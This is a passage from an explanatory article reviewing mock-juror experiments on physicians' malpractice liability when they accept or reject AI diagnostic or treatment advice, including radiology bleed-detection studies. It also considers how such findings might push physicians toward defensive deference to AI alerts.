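| Accepted non-standard advice that was wrong | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected non-standard advice that was right | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Rejected standard advice that was right | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which can't be right on a seven-point scale.)

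The first and third physicians gave the same standard dose and caused the same kind of harm. American participants in 2020 rated that decision 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended it. An AI recommendation also raised ratings of the larger dose by 1.2 points, whereas giving the standard dose instead of the larger one raised ratings by only 0.7 points. So these participants cared more about whether the AI had recommended the treatment than about whether it was standard.

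Tacconelli and colleagues take their results as a sign that the pattern is stable over time. The order of the four American ratings stayed the same, but the AI's support added only 0.4 points in 2023, a third of the earlier figure. Attitudes may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have affected the ratings. All three newer groups rated physicians about the same whether they accepted or rejected non-standard advice, which still contradicts the prediction that only the physician who accepts it is at risk.

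Neither experiment varied what the physician thought before seeing the advice. A physician who accepts a recommendation may have already agreed with it, so these ratings don't show how people judge a physician who acted against their own view.

### Missing a bleed that the AI had found

The experiments closest to the stroke case are about radiologists. In one, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff (the patient or family). *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises the design and results.

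| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the finding too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Jurors were little more lenient when the AI agreed with the radiologist, and the small differences between the first two rows could easily be chance. But they judged the radiologist much more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI caught could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

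Part of this reaction is sensible. An alert is a reason to look again, so a radiologist who misses a bleed after an alert had a better chance of finding it than one who got no alert. But the participants knew that this alert was correct, and most of them didn't know how many other alerts were wrong, so they couldn't judge how much attention a reasonable radiologist would have given it.

### What error rates do to the verdict

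In a fifth version of each case, the AI caught the finding, but participants were also told that half of its positive results are false. This made them less likely to side with the plaintiff, presumably because rejecting such an alert looks less reckless. The 1% figure in the table had a similar effect when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the finding, since a miss by a system that is rarely wrong suggests that the bleed was hard to see.

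Both inferences are weaker than they look. In a group where one patient in a hundred is bleeding, software that never flagged anything would have a false omission rate of 1%, so that rate is less impressive than it sounds. Jurors who heard the detector's sensitivity instead might be less impressed. If half of the alerts are false, a plaintiff's lawyer could ask why anyone would inject a drug that can kill a bleeding patient after a warning that is right half the time. The radiologist's best answer would be the share of alerts that are right after a radiologist has looked and seen no bleeding, which was only 4% in Moscow.

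Error rates might also hurt a physician who followed a false alert. If jurors hear that two in three such alerts are false, some will conclude that false alarms are a normal part of using the detector, and others that acting on one was foolish. An expert would have to explain why a one-in-three chance of a bleed is enough to withhold the drug. Bernstein and colleagues tested only cases in which the radiologist had missed something, so their results don't show how jurors would judge a physician who acted on a false alert.

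### Reading the scan before the AI does

A 2026 follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues in *Nature Health* used a case much like the stroke case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a 50-year-old who arrives at the emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI flags the head scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage.

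The 282 participants read the same case except for the description of the radiologist's routine. Of the 142 told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) told that the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it. This is close to the 56.3% who found a breach in the earlier experiment when the radiologist used no AI, so the extra reading removed most or all of the increase in breach findings associated with rejecting a correct alert.

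The design can't separate the benefit of reading twice from that of reading first. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study, allows for both explanations. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. That fits this case poorly, because the radiologist who read only once had rejected the AI's result. It seems more likely that the mock jurors thought two readings showed more care.

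A physician who records their own reading before opening the AI's result can later prove that they read the scan first. If they then reject an alert that turns out to be right, this experiment suggests that the record will help them, although more than half of jurors may still find against them. If they follow a false alert, the record also shows that their own reading was correct. Nobody appears to have tested whether jurors would then consider the physician careful or blame them for abandoning a correct reading.

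### Physicians who gave up their own view

One older experiment, *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo, 2006), did include a doctor who acted against their own opinion. It gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates stories in which a doctor's decision had turned out badly. The doctor had either agreed with a computerised decision aid, followed it against their own opinion, defied it, or used no aid.

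Participants found less fault with the doctor who followed the aid than with the doctor who used none. They faulted the doctor who rejected its advice about as much as the doctor who used none. Following the aid led to a bad outcome, so the doctor's own opinion was presumably better. This is the best evidence that people may forgive a physician who gives up a correct judgement to follow a system. But it comes from students reading brief stories twenty years ago, well before anyone could have expected an AI system to outperform a doctor.

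For *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a DVD of a filmed malpractice trial to a national sample of adults. The trial concerned an urgent case in which the treating physician had to decide whether a patient with possible appendicitis needed an operation. In some versions, the physician used the Alvarado score, which adds up points for symptoms and test results.

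Using the score had no effect on whether jurors thought the physician had met the standard of care. Jurors looked mainly at whether the decision fitted the patient's symptoms. But among jurors who found against the physician, those who saw a physician reject the score wanted a harsher punishment than those who saw one follow it.

An earlier conference abstract on the trial, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), is less reassuring for physicians who reject advice. In it, Arkes and colleagues reported that jurors were significantly more likely to find a breach if the physician had ignored a high score, which meant appendicitis was probable. They left this result out of the later paper's main conclusions, so it deserves less weight than the finding about punishment.

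The appendicitis trial also can't show how jurors judge a physician when a system contradicts what the physician sees. The score is computed from the symptoms, so a physician who followed it was also acting in line with the symptoms. In the stroke case, the alert contradicts the physician's reading of the scan.

### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

Apart from the filmed trial, participants in these experiments read a short text and answered alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive a judge's instructions and deliberate together. Bernstein and colleagues gave participants in the follow-up a short definition of the duty of care, but nobody cross-examined an expert about the false alarm rate. The 72.9% is therefore not a radiologist's chance of losing such a case. The differences between versions are more informative because every participant in an experiment faced the same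 artificial conditions, though expert testimony could shrink those differences.

The answers also measure how much people blame a physician, which isn't the same as what the law requires. A jury's leniency doesn't make the physician's decision a good one. In England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury, so the results are weak evidence of how a claim there would end. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the English health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

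Most of the experiments also asked participants to judge only the physician, whereas a real plaintiff may sue the hospital and the manufacturer too. In two 2026 studies summarised by the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues found that people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible and consider legal action when AI was involved in the harm than when only a human physician was. This reaction was weaker if the physician had actively worked with the AI instead of just relying on it.

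In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault for an accident among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When they learned that an AI system can't legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the user and the victim. The experiment was about injury law in general, but if jurors in a medical case did the same, a physician could end up with blame they had first placed on the software.

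### Following the AI for legal protection

A physician who reads these results may decide it is safer to follow the AI's recommendation. This would be defensive medicine, in which physicians choose tests or treatments to avoid lawsuits and not because the patient needs them. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI, because a plaintiff can hold it against them if they reject an output that turns out to be right. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests, and in the stroke case, the patient could go without the drug.

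The earlier figures for the stroke patient show how large the distortion might be. The 20% threshold is based on the assumption that the drug seriously harms 32 of every 100 patients who are bleeding, and that withholding it deprives 8 of every 100 patients who are not bleeding of a good recovery. If every harmed patient sues and jurors are equally hard on both kinds of mistake, a physician who only wants to avoid losing in court will use the same 20% threshold.

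Now suppose that jurors find against 73% of physicians who wrongly rejected an alert, as in the bleed experiment, but only 50% of those who wrongly followed one. (The second figure is a guess, because nobody has measured it.) The legally safest threshold drops to

(0.50 × 8) / (0.50 × 8 + 0.73 × 32) ≈ 15%.

A physician who puts the risk at 17% would then be safer in court withholding the drug, although the patient would be better off with it. At 35.5%, the risk after a lone alert in the invented example, withholding is better for both. If the physician recognises an old calcium deposit and the risk falls to 2.3%, giving the drug is better for the patient and also safer for the physician, because a patient who comes to no harm has no reason to sue.

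If the physician suspects a bleed and the AI reports none, following the AI means giving the drug. The same percentages then raise the legally safest threshold to about 27%, so the physician would be legally safer giving the drug to a patient with a 25% risk of a bleed, even though that risk is much too high to justify giving it. But a jury may well be harsher on a physician who wrote down a suspected bleed and gave the drug anyway, particularly if the product isn't authorised to rule out bleeds. The legal incentive to give the drug could then disappear or reverse.

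Whether physicians respond to this incentive is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. One worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice might affect their liability. But all ten were concerned that relying on AI uncritically could itself be negligent, so fear of a lawsuit may also make physicians more sceptical of the output.

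The experiment by Liu and Wu doesn't support the idea that physicians follow AI simply to protect themselves from blame, either. Physicians who had read that they bore full responsibility were less likely to agree with the AI, and less likely to change their diagnosis, than those who shared responsibility with its developers or got a reminder when they disagreed with it. But Liu and Wu didn't tell participants that jurors punish physicians for rejecting good advice, and no patient could sue.

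In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, advises physicians to reject an AI's advice when they have a strong opinion that it is wrong, because doing so could prevent harm.

The pressure to follow AI advice may still grow as AI becomes more common. Tobia and colleagues found that participants' views of what most physicians would do followed the same pattern as their views of what was reasonable, and they expect jurors to favour accepting AI advice more strongly once it is normal practice. If physicians accept the advice partly to protect themselves, they will also make acceptance look normal, whether or not it is better for patients.
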